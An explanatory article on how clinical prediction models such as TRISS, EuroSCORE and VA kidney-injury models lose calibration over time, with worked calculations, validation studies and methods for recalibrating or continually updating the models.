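# Temporal drift in clinical prediction models: outdated treatment practice and missing risk factors

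## What clinical prediction models are and how they lose validity over time

A clinical prediction model is a formula or algorithm that turns a patient's characteristics into an estimated probability of a health outcome. Diagnostic models estimate the chance that a patient has a disease now, while prognostic models estimate the chance of a later event, such as death after an operation or a heart attack within ten years. Doctors use these estimates to counsel patients and families and to decide whom to treat. Health services use them to compare hospitals whose patients are not equally ill.

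Developers build every clinical prediction model from data on a group of past patients, called the development cohort. The formula usually stays fixed afterwards, while treatments, patients and record-keeping keep changing. Temporal drift is the change over calendar time in how well a fixed model's predictions match outcomes.

### One patient's risk, worked out

The Trauma and Injury Severity Score (TRISS) estimates whether an injured patient will survive. It has only three predictors, and it is old. Sulej-Niemiec, Kopta and colleagues (2026), in *Trauma scoring systems for evaluating trauma center triage criteria in older adults*, trace it to the Major Trauma Outcome Study, which grew out of research begun in 1982, and describe it as still in wide use. For blunt injuries the equation is:

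b = −0.4499 + 0.8085 × RTS − 0.0835 × ISS − 1.7430 × A

probability of survival = 1 / (1 + e^(−b))

RTS is the Revised Trauma Score, which combines consciousness, blood pressure and breathing rate on a scale from 0 to 7.84, where higher is better. ISS is the Injury Severity Score, which runs from 1 to 75, where higher is worse. A is 1 for patients aged 55 or over and 0 for younger patients. The first number, −0.4499, is the intercept, and the other three are the weights of the predictors. The intercept plus the weighted predictors gives b, the log-odds of survival, which the second line converts into a probability between 0 and 1. This is logistic regression, the most common form of clinical prediction model.

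A 60-year-old has a severe head injury (grade 4) and a serious chest injury (grade 3) after a car crash. The ISS is the sum of the squared grades, 16 + 9 = 25. The patient is drowsy, with a Glasgow Coma Scale score of 11, but has normal blood pressure and breathing, which gives an RTS of 6.904. Then b = −0.4499 + 5.5819 − 2.0875 − 1.7430 = 1.3015. The probability of survival is 78.6%, so the risk of death is 21.4%. For a 54-year-old with the same injuries and RTS, the risk of death is 4.5%.

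The calculation does not use the year, so a patient with these values has a predicted risk of 21.4% whether assessed in 1990 or today.

### How to tell whether the predictions are right

Discrimination is how well a model ranks patients who have the outcome above those who do not. Its usual measure is the c-statistic, which for a yes-or-no outcome equals the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC, or AUC). Write p for a patient's predicted risk, and let y be 1 if the outcome occurred and 0 if it did not. For a randomly chosen pair of patients i and j, one with the outcome and one without:

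c = P(p_i > p_j | y_i = 1, y_j = 0)

The c-statistic counts tied predictions as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. *Perioperative risk scores* (Bedford, Redfern and colleagues, 2024) points out that the c-statistic doesn't measure whether predicted risks are too high or too low overall.

That is the business of calibration, how closely predicted probabilities agree with the observed frequency of the outcome. Among patients with a predicted risk of 10%, ten in every hundred should have the outcome. The simplest summary is the observed-to-expected ratio, the number of events that occurred divided by the number the model predicted:

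O:E = Σ y_i / Σ p_i

Below 1, the model predicts too many events. (Some authors print the inverse, E/O.) Two further measures come from a new regression on later patients, with the old model's prediction as its only input. Writing logit(p) for ln[p / (1 − p)]:

calibration intercept a: logit P(y_i = 1) = a + logit(p_i)

calibration slope s: logit P(y_i = 1) = a′ + s × logit(p_i)

The first line fixes the coefficient on the old prediction at 1. The second leaves it free, and its constant a′ has no special meaning. The target is 0 for the intercept and 1 for the slope. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) explain in *Calibration* how to read departures from these values. A negative intercept means that the model overestimates risk on average. A slope below 1 means that its predictions are too extreme, too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk ones. A model can meet both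 targets and still be wrong at some levels of predicted risk, so a plot of observed against predicted risk is still worth drawing.

A model can drift without its c-statistic falling. Suppose 300 patients fall into three groups, and a model ranks the groups correctly by risk but predicts twice the actual risk for each.

| Group | Patients | True risk | Deaths | Predicted risk | Predicted deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
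| Low | 100 | 2% | 2 | 4% | 4 |
| Middle | 100 | 10% | 10 | 20% | 20 |
| High | 100 | 30% | 30 | 60% | 60 |
| All | 300 | 14% | 42 | 28% | 84 |

Pairing each of the 42 patients who died with each of the 258 who survived gives 10,836 pairs. The patient who died had the higher prediction in 6,620 pairs, and the two tied in 3,196. Counting each tie as half, the c-statistic is (6,620 + 1,598) / 10,836 = 0.76. The true risks give the same c-statistic as the doubled ones because they rank the patients in the same order. It is below 1 because chance decides who dies within each group. The O:E ratio, however, is 42/84 = 0.5, and the calibration intercept is about −1.11. The slope is about 0.81 because doubling a probability moves a high risk further on the log-odds scale than a low one. A hospital that gave extra treatment to everyone above a 15% risk would treat 200 of these patients using the doubled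 predictions, instead of 100 using the true risks.

Van Calster and colleagues' 2019 article cites a comparison, on two million patients, of two models of ten-year cardiovascular risk in Britain. A Framingham equation associated with the guidance body NICE ranked patients slightly better than the British model QRISK2, with an AUC of 0.776 against 0.771, but it overestimated risk. At the usual treatment threshold of 20%, it selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, while the well-calibrated QRISK2 selected 110.

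TRISS still ranks patients well after some forty years. Tachino, Seno and colleagues (2026), in *Novel Online Platform for Trauma Care*, applied the equation above to 80,964 Japanese patients from 2019 to 2022 and found an AUROC of 0.889, though they write that its coefficients have fallen behind advances in treatment. Sulej-Niemiec and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.888 in 6,541 injured patients aged 65 or over at one Polish hospital. The average predicted risk in that group corresponds to about 185 deaths, but 123 occurred, an O:E ratio of roughly 0.66. Better care since the 1980s may explain part of the gap. The equation's form also contributes, because it gives everyone over 55 a risk of death of at least 1.7%, even for the most trivial injury, and most of these patients had minor injuries.

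### Why the data behind a model are old

An apparent remedy for drift is to use newer data, which are often available for short-term outcomes. But a model of ten-year risk needs patients who entered the data at least ten years ago, because nobody else has been followed long enough to show what happens in the tenth year. In *Temporal recalibration for improving prognostic model development and risk predictions*, Booth, Riley and colleagues (2020) measured the error this causes when survival is improving. They built a model of death from colon cancer using data on 48,861 Americans diagnosed between 1996 and 2005, then tested it on 5,601 people diagnosed in 2006 and followed until 2015. The model predicted 17% more deaths by ten years than occurred, and actual survival was 5.6 percentage points higher than predicted.

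They then re-estimated the baseline survival using only follow-up time in 2004 and 2005, keeping the predictor weights unchanged. The excess fell to 9%, a reduction of a little under half, and the c-statistic stayed at 0.788. The correction could hardly have removed all the error, because even in a recent window, people in their ninth or tenth year after diagnosis were first treated in the mid-1990s, and data from 2005 cannot reflect later improvements. *Using temporal recalibration to improve the calibration of risk prediction models*, the team's 2023 follow-up article, extends the warning to patients who may die of several causes, for whom outdated data can inflate the predicted risk of death both from particular causes and overall.

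Rare outcomes also force model builders to use older data, even when follow-up is short. Elayan, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting for case-mix shift when developing clinical prediction models*, studied cardiac arrest outside hospital within 90 days of discharge after a heart attack. Only 351 of 166,394 Swedish patients had one, about 1 in 500. They calculated that a model with seven predictors would need at least 33,123 patients. Collecting that many takes years. If the outcome is becoming steadily more or less common, a model fitted to a five-year window is calibrated to the middle of the window, not its end, as Jenkins, Martin and colleagues (2021) describe in *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models*.

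Researchers then have to wait for the data. The Swedish study, which linked three national registries, covered patients from 2009 to 2017 and appeared in 2025. In *External validation of the TRISS, CRASH, and IMPACT prognostic models*, Maeda, Ichikawa and colleagues (2019) tested brain injury models on Japanese patients from 2009 to 2011 because those were the most recent records in the national database open to researchers. They acknowledged that outcomes had probably improved since.

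A clinical prediction model can remain in use for decades. The core version of IMPACT uses age, motor response and pupil reaction to predict death after brain injury. Its developers used data from 8,509 patients in studies conducted between 1984 and 1997. The 2024 *Guidelines for Neuroprognostication in Critically Ill Adults with Moderate–Severe Traumatic Brain Injury* still suggest, as a weak recommendation, that doctors counselling families regard it as a moderately reliable predictor of death within six months.

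### Four changes that make a fixed model wrong

Any logistic model has the form

logit P(Y = 1 | X) = β0 + β1X1 + β2X2 + …

where Y is the outcome and the X's are the predictors. Time can change the intercept β0, the mix of X values among the patients who arrive, one or more of the weights, or the way hospitals measure and code X and Y. These changes leave different traces.

| What changes | Discrimination | Calibration |
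|---|---|---|
| Baseline risk | Almost unchanged | O:E ratio and intercept move; slope stays near 1 |
| Case mix (prognostic model) | Rises or falls with the spread of risks | Holds, if the model is right for each kind of patient and nothing outside it shifts |
| Effect of a predictor | Usually falls | Errors differ between patients, sometimes in sign |
| Measurement or coding | Falls if the new values are noisier; barely moves under a uniform shift | Often wrong, in either direction |

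**Baseline risk** is the risk at fixed values of the predictors. Suppose better intensive care halved the odds of death for every trauma patient. The 60-year-old's risk would fall from 21.4% to 12.0%, but TRISS would still predict 21.4%. The ranking of patients by risk would not change. The calibration intercept would be ln(0.5), or −0.69, and the slope would be exactly 1. When only baseline risk changes in this way, recalibrating the intercept is enough to correct the model.

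In real data, drift can be confined almost entirely to a model's intercept. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* (2026) used a registry of intensive care patients in Silesia from 2010 to 2020 and found that 15 of 37 adjusted associations between patient characteristics and death differed significantly between eras. Even so, a model built on the early patients kept its discrimination in later patients, and its calibration slopes stayed near 1. Only the intercept shifted, and the model predicted too many deaths. The article attributes the stable discrimination and slopes to changes in the individual associations that partly cancelled each other out. It calls an intercept-only shift "level drift", as opposed to "structural drift", in which the weights change so much that adjusting the intercept cannot restore agreement between predicted and observed deaths.

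**Case mix** is the distribution of patient characteristics in the population to which a model is applied. In a pure case-mix shift, this distribution changes, but a patient with given characteristics has the same risk as before. For example, if the model gives the true risks of 2%, 10% and 30% in the earlier invented table, and the hospital stops admitting the low-risk group, every remaining prediction is still correct. The c-statistic nevertheless drops from 0.76 to 0.66, because the remaining patients are more alike and therefore harder to tell apart.

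van Amsterdam (2024), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, turned this into a general result. Discrimination depends on how predictions are distributed among patients with the outcome and among patients without it. Calibration depends on how often the outcome occurs at given values of the predictors. In prognosis the predictors are typically causes of a later outcome, so a case-mix shift changes how common the causes are. It leaves calibration intact and moves discrimination. Diagnosis usually runs the other way, from symptoms back to the disease that produced them. There a shift means that the disease becomes more or less common, so discrimination holds and calibration fails.

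To test this, van Amsterdam analyzed 1,170 published validations of 342 cardiovascular models. The relative change in AUC between development and validation varied about eight times as much for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones. This agrees with the theory, but only 16 of the validations were of diagnostic models, and the data included no calibration figures.

The theorem also depends on conditions that often fail in practice. The model must be perfectly calibrated across the development cohort, and the new patients must fall within the range of the old ones. Anything that affects the outcome but is missing from the model must also stay the same. For example, if smoking declines and the model has no term for it, the change will look like a fall in baseline risk.

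**The effect of a predictor** changes when a characteristic becomes more or less dangerous, for example because a new treatment helps some patients but not others. *Improvement of the performance of survival prediction* (de Munter, ter Bogt and colleagues, 2018) gives the coefficients of a TRISS model refitted to 15,530 Dutch patients admitted in 2015. Being 55 or older multiplies the odds of death by 5.7 in the original equation and by 16 in the Dutch version. With the Dutch weights, the 60-year-old's risk of death rises from 21.4% to 28%, while the 54-year-old's falls from 4.5% to 2.3%. Changing the intercept would move both risks in the same direction, so only refitting the weights can make both corrections.

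Not all of this is due to thirty years of change in medicine. One in six of the Dutch patients was an older person with a broken hip, a group that many trauma registries leave out. TRISS also puts everyone over 54 into one category, so its age weight must rise when the patients in that category are older, even if the effect of each year of age hasn't changed. When a model codes a predictor this crudely, a shift in case mix can look like a change in the predictor's effect. When de Munter and colleagues entered age in years, the AUROC in patients from the following year rose from 0.85 to 0.88.

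**Measurement and coding** can change even when patients don't. The injury grades used to calculate the ISS come from a dictionary that its editors have revised repeatedly since 1971, so a score of 25 today may not describe the same injuries as it did in the 1980s. If new coding rules added four points to everyone's ISS, TRISS would raise every patient's predicted odds of death by 40%. Patients would still be ranked in the same order, but the O:E ratio would fall. Random error instead blurs the differences between patients, lowers the c-statistic and makes predictions too extreme. Even better measurement can make predictions less accurate, because the model's weights were fitted to the old measurements. Jenkins and colleagues cite a study in which changed measurement procedures led to miscalibration in nine real examples.

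The same problem can affect the outcome. If a hospital starts checking for delirium more than once a day, it will find more cases, and a model that predicts delirium will then seem to underestimate the risk.

In practice the four changes overlap, and calibration usually suffers first, though not always. *Validation of risk prediction models applied to longitudinal electronic health record data* (2022) tested three statistical models (Framingham, QRISK and ASSIGN) and several machine learning models on patients from 2000 to 2010. Every model's AUROC fell as the gap from the reference years 1999–2000 widened, and it fell more for heart failure and stroke than for coronary heart disease. A steady AUROC is weak evidence that a model is sound, but a falling one still needs an explanation, and case mix is only one possible cause.

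### Why one validation is not enough

Researchers often describe a model as "validated" once it has performed well on patients from outside its development cohort. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) argue in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* that no model is permanently validated, because patient populations and measurement procedures differ between hospitals and countries and change over time. A single validation study therefore shows only how a model performed in one place and period. Temporal validation, which tests the model on patients from a later period than the development cohort, adds evidence from a second period but does not guarantee how the model will perform the year after.

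Researchers tested a model for death in hospital from Covid-19 in 24 cohorts from 16 countries. The pooled c-statistic was a respectable 0.77, and the pooled ratio of observed to expected deaths (O:E) was 0.65. The likely range for that ratio in a new setting was 0.23 to 1.89, so deaths at another hospital might be about a quarter of the number predicted or nearly twice as many. A study of only one cohort could have supported a confident conclusion for or against the model, depending on the cohort.

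Using a prognostic model can also reduce its accuracy. If doctors treat patients because the model predicts a high risk of death, and the treatment works, fewer patients die than predicted and the model appears to overestimate risk. Whether this is an error depends on whether the model was meant to predict risk under current care or risk without treatment.

Van Calster and colleagues still want more validation, in more places, and fewer new models. They recommend that a hospital validate a model locally before adopting it, then monitor it and update it where calibration has become a problem. A good result is still useful, because a calibration curve close to the ideal line in a large sample shows that the risk estimates were right for that setting at that time. The argument does not establish how quickly any particular model goes out of date, which can only be determined from data on that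 model.

Van Amsterdam argues that if a model's discrimination (c-statistic) and calibration both hold steady across two settings, the most likely explanation is that the settings hardly differed, so the model has barely been tested. For a prognostic model, stable calibration with a changed c-statistic is more convincing.

Jenkins and colleagues favour models that update continually, but they make an exception for audits that compare hospitals, where every hospital needs to be judged by the same standard.

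## EuroSCORE: a heart surgery score as operative mortality fell

The European System for Cardiac Operative Risk Evaluation (EuroSCORE) estimates the chance that an adult will die soon after heart surgery. Studies usually count deaths in hospital or within 30 days of surgery. Its developers published EuroSCORE in 1999 as a points system, the additive EuroSCORE. According to *Risk Stratification for Postoperative Mortality in Cardiac Surgery*, a 2026 review, the logistic EuroSCORE followed in 2003 because the points tended to underestimate risk in high-risk patients. The logistic version is a regression equation of the same form as TRISS. EuroSCORE II succeeded both versions in 2012.

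The logistic version has 17 risk factors. Some describe the patient, such as age, lung disease and how well the left ventricle pumps. Others describe the operation, which counts as riskier if it is an emergency, involves the aorta in the chest, or is anything other than an isolated coronary artery bypass graft (CABG), in which the surgeon only routes blood around blocked heart arteries. The weights come from data on 13,302 patients in eight European countries. According to *Cardiac surgery risk-stratification models*, hospitals collected the data between September and December 1995, so the data were about seven years old when the logistic equation appeared.

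According to BMJ's *EuroSCORE updated* (2012), doctors based many conversations before surgery about risk, benefit and consent on the score. Auditors added up the predicted risks of a hospital's patients to get the expected number of deaths, and compared it with the actual number. Keogh (2006), in *Logistic, additive or historical*, noted that both early versions had served to compare institutions, but argued that they were no longer robust enough to compare individual surgeons.

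### Fewer deaths, higher scores

The national heart surgery registry for England and Wales holds records of 317,292 procedures from April 2001 to March 2011. Over that decade, in-hospital mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%, while the mean logistic EuroSCORE rose from 5.6% to 7.6%. The ratio of observed to expected deaths fell from 0.76 to 0.37, and the c-statistic stayed between 0.79 and 0.85.

The score could rise while deaths fell because it depends only on patients' characteristics and the operation they have. Patients' mean age rose from 64.6 to 67.2 years, and isolated CABG fell from 67.5% to 51.2% of procedures. Both changes raised the predicted risk. Baseline risk fell over the same years, but the equation was fixed, so its predictions could not reflect that fall.

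A rough calculation separates the two trends. At the start of the period, 0.76 deaths occurred for every death predicted. At the same ratio, the mean prediction of 7.6% at the end of the period would have meant that about 5.8% of patients died. The actual figure was 2.8%, around half as many. Crude mortality fell by only a third because surgeons were operating on patients with higher predicted risks. Some of the halving may be an artefact, since more thorough recording of risk factors would also raise the scores, and these averages cannot distinguish better records from sicker patients.

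Ageing did not fully explain the higher scores. *Cardiac surgery in older patients* examined two age groups in a national series from 2002 to 2016, and the mean score rose in both.

| Patients | Mean predicted risk, start → end | Deaths, start → end | O:E, start → end |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults, 2001–2011 | 5.6% → 7.6% | 4.1% → 2.8% | 0.76 → 0.37 |
| Aged 70–79, 2002–2016 | 7.9% → 10.6% | 5.1% → 3.0% | 0.65 → 0.28 |
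| Aged 80 and over, 2002–2016 | 14.2% → 15.0% | 8.9% → 4.4% | 0.63 → 0.29 |

In 2001, the score already predicted about a third more deaths than occurred. Care may have improved between 1995 and 2001, or British results may have been better than the European average from the beginning.

### Correcting one patient's prediction

Suppose a surgeon in 2011 had a patient with a logistic EuroSCORE of 15%. The simplest correction moves the intercept until the average prediction matches the average outcome. On the log-odds scale, getting from 7.6% to 2.8% takes a shift of

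ln(0.028 / 0.972) − ln(0.076 / 0.924) = −3.55 − (−2.50) = −1.05

The patient's log-odds are ln(0.15 / 0.85) = −1.73. Adding −1.05 gives −2.78, which converts back to a risk of 5.8%. The surgeon would quote about a one in seventeen chance of dying instead of one in seven, which could change a patient's mind about the operation.

The answer is approximate partly because the log-odds of an average risk are not the average of the patients' log-odds. In an invented group, 80% of patients have a predicted risk of 4% and 20% have a predicted risk of 22%. Their average is 7.6%, but a shift of −1.05 lowers it to 2.9%, not 2.8%. Reaching 2.8% requires a shift of −1.10, which would put the patient with a 15% predicted risk at 5.5%. An analyst with individual records avoids this problem by estimating the calibration intercept directly.

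More seriously, a single shift assumes that the odds of death fell by the same proportion for everyone. If some operations became much safer and others hardly changed, the corrected risk would still be too high for patients whose operations became safer and too low for the rest.

### Comparing hospitals with an outdated score

Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2013) reported in *Dynamic clinical prediction models for cardiac surgery*, slides for a surgeons' meeting, that predicted mortality in April 2010 was 2.7 times observed mortality. They also plotted mortality rates against numbers of procedures, once with the logistic EuroSCORE and once with a recalibrated version, and labelled the result "Misrepresentation".

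A hypothetical hospital performs 1,000 operations on a typical mix of patients, and 50 of them die. The logistic EuroSCORE predicts 76 deaths, so the O:E ratio is 0.66 and the hospital appears to have saved 26 lives. At the national death rate of 2.8%, however, 28 patients would have died, which gives a ratio of 1.79, far above what chance would explain in a unit of this size. An auditor who relied on the old score would have missed the need to investigate the hospital.

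Auditors could avoid this error without changing the model by comparing each hospital's O:E ratio with the national ratio of 0.37 instead of 1. But that works only if the model overpredicts equally for every kind of patient. If it overpredicts more for some operations, hospitals that do many of them will look better than they should.

### Three ways to let a model change with time

Hickey and colleagues concluded that doing nothing was not an option. Jenkins, Sperrin and colleagues (2018) reviewed the alternatives in *Dynamic models to predict health outcomes*. They found eleven methodological papers describing seven methods, which they sorted into three families.

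The first family of methods updates the model in batches, for example once a year. Analysts apply the current model to the new patients and compare its predictions with what happened. They can then re-estimate only the intercept, or also multiply all the weights by a common factor. If that isn't enough, they can re-estimate individual weights or add new predictors. A variant, the rolling window, refits the model each year to only the latest two years of data. Batches need to be large, because a model fitted to a few dozen deaths is unstable. A patient's calculated risk also jumps on the day of the update, although nothing about the patient has changed.

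Bayesian updating, the second family, is more gradual. It keeps an estimate of each weight together with a measure of how precise that estimate is. Before new data arrive, it lowers the precision slightly, because the true weight may have moved since the last update. It then combines the old estimate with the evidence from the new data. For a single weight, the calculation is approximately

b_updated = (λ × P_old × b_old + P_new × b_new) / (λ × P_old + P_new)

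where b is the estimate, P is its precision (1 divided by the squared standard error), and λ is a "forgetting factor" just below 1. Say the current weight for some risk factor is 0.60 with a standard error of 0.10, and the latest month on its own suggests 0.20 with a standard error of 0.20. The precisions are 100 and 25. With λ at 0.99, the updated weight is 0.52. The model has moved towards the new evidence, but only part of the way, because one month contains few deaths.

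With a forgetting factor of λ, a batch of data keeps λ^k of its original weight after k updates. One study in the review updated monthly with λ at 0.99, which leaves ten-year-old data with 30% of their weight. If every month brings equally informative data, the most recent two years of a ten-year record carry 31% of the total weight, compared with 20% without forgetting. At λ = 0.95 they would carry 71%. A lower λ lets the model follow change faster, but its estimates rest on fewer deaths and become noisier.

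The third family makes the coefficients functions of calendar time. In the simplest version only the intercept changes:

logit P(Y = 1) = β0 + β_time × t + β1X1 + β2X2 + …

Here t is the date of the operation. Analysts fit this model once, using all the data they have, and the time term carries the past trend forward. This approach does not need a stream of new data, but it relies on the trend continuing. Jenkins and colleagues knew of no one who had used it to correct calibration drift in health care.

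All three families work best when change is steady. A new surgical technique or a new way of recording data can shift risk abruptly, and the review found little work on how dynamic models respond. Validation is also difficult when the model keeps changing, because by the time doctors read the results, they are using a later version. The review found no dynamic model in clinical use in 2018.

### Which EuroSCORE weights moved

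In *Dynamic prediction modeling approaches for cardiac surgery*, Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2013) used British registry data to compare four approaches to modelling risk with the logistic EuroSCORE's risk factors: a model that never changed, periodic refitting, a rolling window, and dynamic logistic regression, a form of Bayesian updating. They first fitted the models to data from 2001–02, then updated the dynamic version every month until 2011.

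The intercept fell steadily as mortality declined. The weights for operative urgency and for a ruptured wall between the ventricles after a heart attack stayed fairly stable, but poor left ventricular function and surgery on the thoracic aorta came to add less risk than in the static model.

The correction of −1.05 is therefore too small for some patients, such as those having aortic surgery, who benefited from both the general fall in risk and a further fall specific to that operation. Comparing each hospital with the national O:E ratio would also not have been entirely fair, because a hospital that did a lot of aortic surgery would have looked better than its results deserved. Recalibrating the intercept would have removed much of the error, but not the part that was specific to the type of operation.

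Hickey and colleagues tracked the weights over time but, as the review by Jenkins and colleagues points out, did not test the accuracy of the resulting predictions. Jenkins, Martin and colleagues later ran such a test at Wythenshawe Hospital in Manchester, reported in *Comparing Predictive Performance of Time Invariant and Time Variant Clinical Prediction Models*. They fitted four models to 3,021 operations from 2009 to 2011, using most of EuroSCORE II's predictors, and followed their performance in 7,749 later operations up to June 2019. One model never changed, one was recalibrated yearly, one was Bayesian and updated after every patient, and one had an intercept that varied with time. Because a continually changing model is difficult to validate, they assessed the Bayesian model with prequential testing, in which the model predicts each outcome before being updated with it.

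The Bayesian model did best, with a c-statistic of 0.778 over the whole test period. Yearly recalibration kept calibration almost as good, and the team judged it probably sufficient for hospitals without a continuous supply of data. The model with the time-varying intercept did worst on every measure, even compared with the model that was never updated. Its c-statistic was 0.686 and its calibration intercept was −0.69, which means it predicted roughly twice the actual odds of death. It had extrapolated a linear trend from three years of data over the next seven and a half years. The comparison comes from one hospital, and only 92 patients died in the first three years, so the size of the differences may not apply elsewhere, though extrapolating a short trend is probably risky in other hospitals too.

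### Whether EuroSCORE II solved the problem

The EuroSCORE team replaced the model rather than updating it continually. Nashef, Sharples and colleagues (2012) collected data on 22,381 consecutive patients from 154 hospitals in 43 countries. Of these patients, 3.9% died, while the logistic EuroSCORE predicted 7.6%. The new model, EuroSCORE II, has 18 predictors. In the 5,553 patients the team set aside for testing, it predicted 3.95% mortality against an actual 4.18%, with a c-statistic of 0.81. Britain's Society for Cardiothoracic Surgery recommended EuroSCORE II the same year.

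In *Dynamics in cardiac surgery*, van Dijk, Leeuwenberg and colleagues (2023) tested EuroSCORE II quarter by quarter on 103,404 procedures in the Dutch registry from 2013 to 2019. The c-statistic was between 0.82 and 0.89, but the model overpredicted mortality in every quarter, with observed-to-expected (O:E) ratios from 0.50 to 0.95. It also overpredicted mortality for every major type of operation. For isolated CABG, about 1.0% of patients died when the model predicted 1.5%, and for aortic valve surgery yearly mortality was 2.9% to 3.5% against predictions of 4.6% to 5.1%.

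Van Dijk and colleagues found no substantial deterioration in the model's performance over the seven years, although the patients changed considerably, with elective operations falling from 75% to 54% of the total. The model overestimated mortality in Dutch hospitals from the first year of the study, perhaps because their results were better than the average across 43 countries. This error therefore differs from the temporal drift of the first EuroSCORE. Calibration slopes were close to 1, so a lower intercept would have corrected most of the error at any point.

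The exact ratios are less certain because more than a third of the patients lacked at least one value, most often the grade of heart failure symptoms, and the team estimated the missing values statistically. Results from one hospital can also differ from national results. *Prospective validation of the EuroSCORE II risk model*, a 2018 study at a single Dutch centre, found that EuroSCORE II outperformed its predecessor except in emergency surgery. Van Dijk and colleagues note that the model underestimated mortality in that hospital.

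### Machine learning with the same predictors

Sinha, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of machine learning techniques in prediction of mortality following cardiac surgery*, examined whether more flexible models stay accurate for longer than a logistic regression. They used records of 227,087 adults who had heart surgery in the UK between 2012 and March 2019. They trained several models on the 18 EuroSCORE II predictors using operations up to the end of 2016, then tested them on later operations. The models included XGBoost and random forest, which combine the results of many decision trees, and a logistic regression with new weights.

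On the later patients, the AUROC was 0.818 for EuroSCORE II, 0.822 for the retrained regression and 0.834 for both tree-based models. The expected calibration error, which is the average gap between predicted and observed risk across groups of patients, was 0.52 percentage points for EuroSCORE II, 0.23 for the retrained regression and 0.39 for XGBoost, the better calibrated of the tree-based models. Newer data alone therefore more than halved the error. The tree-based models ranked patients slightly better, an improvement whose clinical impact Sinha and colleagues call modest.

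All the new models tended to overestimate risk as time passed, although the tree-based models and a neural network drifted less than EuroSCORE II. Calibration also varied markedly between hospitals, but differed little between models within the same hospital. This suggests that the 18 predictors omit something about local patients or practice that affects survival. If so, changing the algorithm would not supply the missing information.

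Dong, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Drift in Machine Learning Models for Cardiac Surgery Risk Prediction*, used the same records to follow the models month by month. Every model's AUROC declined between January 2017 and March 2019. Based on fitted trends, the loss was about 0.01 for random forest, 0.02 for XGBoost, 0.025 for the retrained regression and 0.04 for the neural network. Only the regression showed no clear decline in calibration. Dips in performance coincided with abrupt shifts in the mix of elective, urgent and emergency operations, which suggests that case mix was one cause. However, 27 months is a short period, and the monthly figures also had a seasonal pattern.

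Dong and colleagues rank EuroSCORE II last by a wide margin, but that result is doubtful. Their calibration figure for it corresponds to an average error of 36 percentage points, about seventy times the error that Sinha and colleagues reported for the same score on the same national data. EuroSCORE II predicted an average mortality of around 3% in these patients, and fewer than 3% died, so an average error of 36 points is impossible if the predictions are ordinary probabilities. The comparison among the retrained models is more credible than the comparison with EuroSCORE II.

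### Validations in 2026

Recent studies have found the opposite error, with EuroSCORE II predicting too few deaths. *Factors Associated with Hospital Length of Stay After Coronary Artery Bypass Grafting* (September 2026) reported 44 deaths within 30 days, compared with 30.6 predicted, an O:E ratio of 1.44. The calibration slope was 1.008 and the intercept 0.385, so adding 0.385 to each patient's log-odds would correct nearly all of the miscalibration. Discrimination was weaker, with a c-statistic of 0.69. In patients who had undergone heart surgery before, *Early Mortality in Reoperative Cardiac Surgery* (August 2026) found a c-statistic of 0.80 and an O:E ratio of 1.46. An intercept change might not be enough for these patients, because the ratio rose to 2.06 among those with a predicted risk of 10% to 20%.

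The largest errors come from a Latin American centre 2,600 metres above sea level. *External validation of EuroSCORE II, additive EuroSCORE, and the STS predicted risk* (October 2026) reports O:E ratios from 2.14 for operations that included CABG to 4.67 for surgery on the thoracic aorta, though the second figure is based on ten deaths. The additive EuroSCORE of 1999 came much closer for the CABG group, at 1.28. The older score fit better because it predicts more deaths and more patients died at this centre, not because patients from 1995 are a better guide to surgery today. In Hong Kong, researchers reported in April 2026 that EuroSCORE II was well calibrated.

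These results show differences between settings more than changes over time. None of them can show whether EuroSCORE II has drifted since 2012 or was never accurate in that setting. To find out, a hospital has to follow its own O:E ratio over several years, as the Dutch registry did.

Local updating is feasible where good registries exist. Roefs, Sartipy and colleagues (2026), in *Refitting EuroSCORE II for 120-Day Mortality After Coronary Artery Bypass Grafting*, adapted the score using 45,016 Dutch operations and tested the result on 16,374 Swedish ones. In the Dutch data, the refitted model ranked patients about as well as the original, and adding an interaction between age and sex made only a marginal difference. In the Swedish data, the refitted model had better calibration and discrimination than the original. It covers only elective and urgent isolated CABG, and predicts death within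 120 days instead of in-hospital death.

In their 2013 slides, Hickey and colleagues asked whether it was sensible to wait for a third EuroSCORE. The EuroSCORE project, run by Royal Papworth Hospital in Cambridge, has since told surgeons that its 2010 recalibration is out of date and invited hospitals to contribute data for a new one. In July 2026, EuroSCORE 3 was in development, and the project's website still offered the original additive and logistic calculators alongside EuroSCORE II.

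## Kidney injury models in US veterans' hospitals: detecting drift and choosing an update

The EuroSCORE team took thirteen years to replace its first score. A hospital that wants to correct a model sooner has to decide when the model has drifted enough to need attention and how much of it to change. Much of the research on both decisions comes from Sharon Davis, Michael Matheny and colleagues at Vanderbilt University. They use records from the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs a national health system for veterans. With these records, they could build models on one year of admissions and track those models for most of a decade.

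### Seven models of kidney injury

Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, modelled the risk that a patient would develop acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, while in hospital. They used a different method to fit each of seven models to VA admissions from 2003, then applied the models unchanged to admissions in each of the next nine years. The methods were forms of regression and machine learning, including a random forest and a neural network, which passes the predictors through layers of simple calculations.

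Discrimination remained stable for every model, with c-statistics of roughly 0.75, but calibration got worse. The regression models predicted too many kidney injuries, and the excess grew over the years. The random forest and the neural network also overpredicted, but the excess was small and stable. Their predictions matched the observed rates over a wider range of risks than those of the regression models, and this range covered more of the admissions.

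Over the same years, the incidence of kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. Patients became older, more of them had diabetes or a history of cancer, and their use of various medicines increased. If a model's average prediction had stayed at 7.7%, its O:E ratio would have fallen to 0.81. The ratio may have fallen further, because older and sicker patients usually get higher predictions, as they did from EuroSCORE.

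Davis and colleagues found that the rise in overprediction was most clearly linked to the fall in incidence. The differences between methods coincided with changes in how strongly individual predictors were associated with kidney injury. It is less certain why the methods reacted differently. A random forest combines many trees that use different predictors, so a change in one association may affect it less than a regression, which gives each predictor a single weight for all patients.

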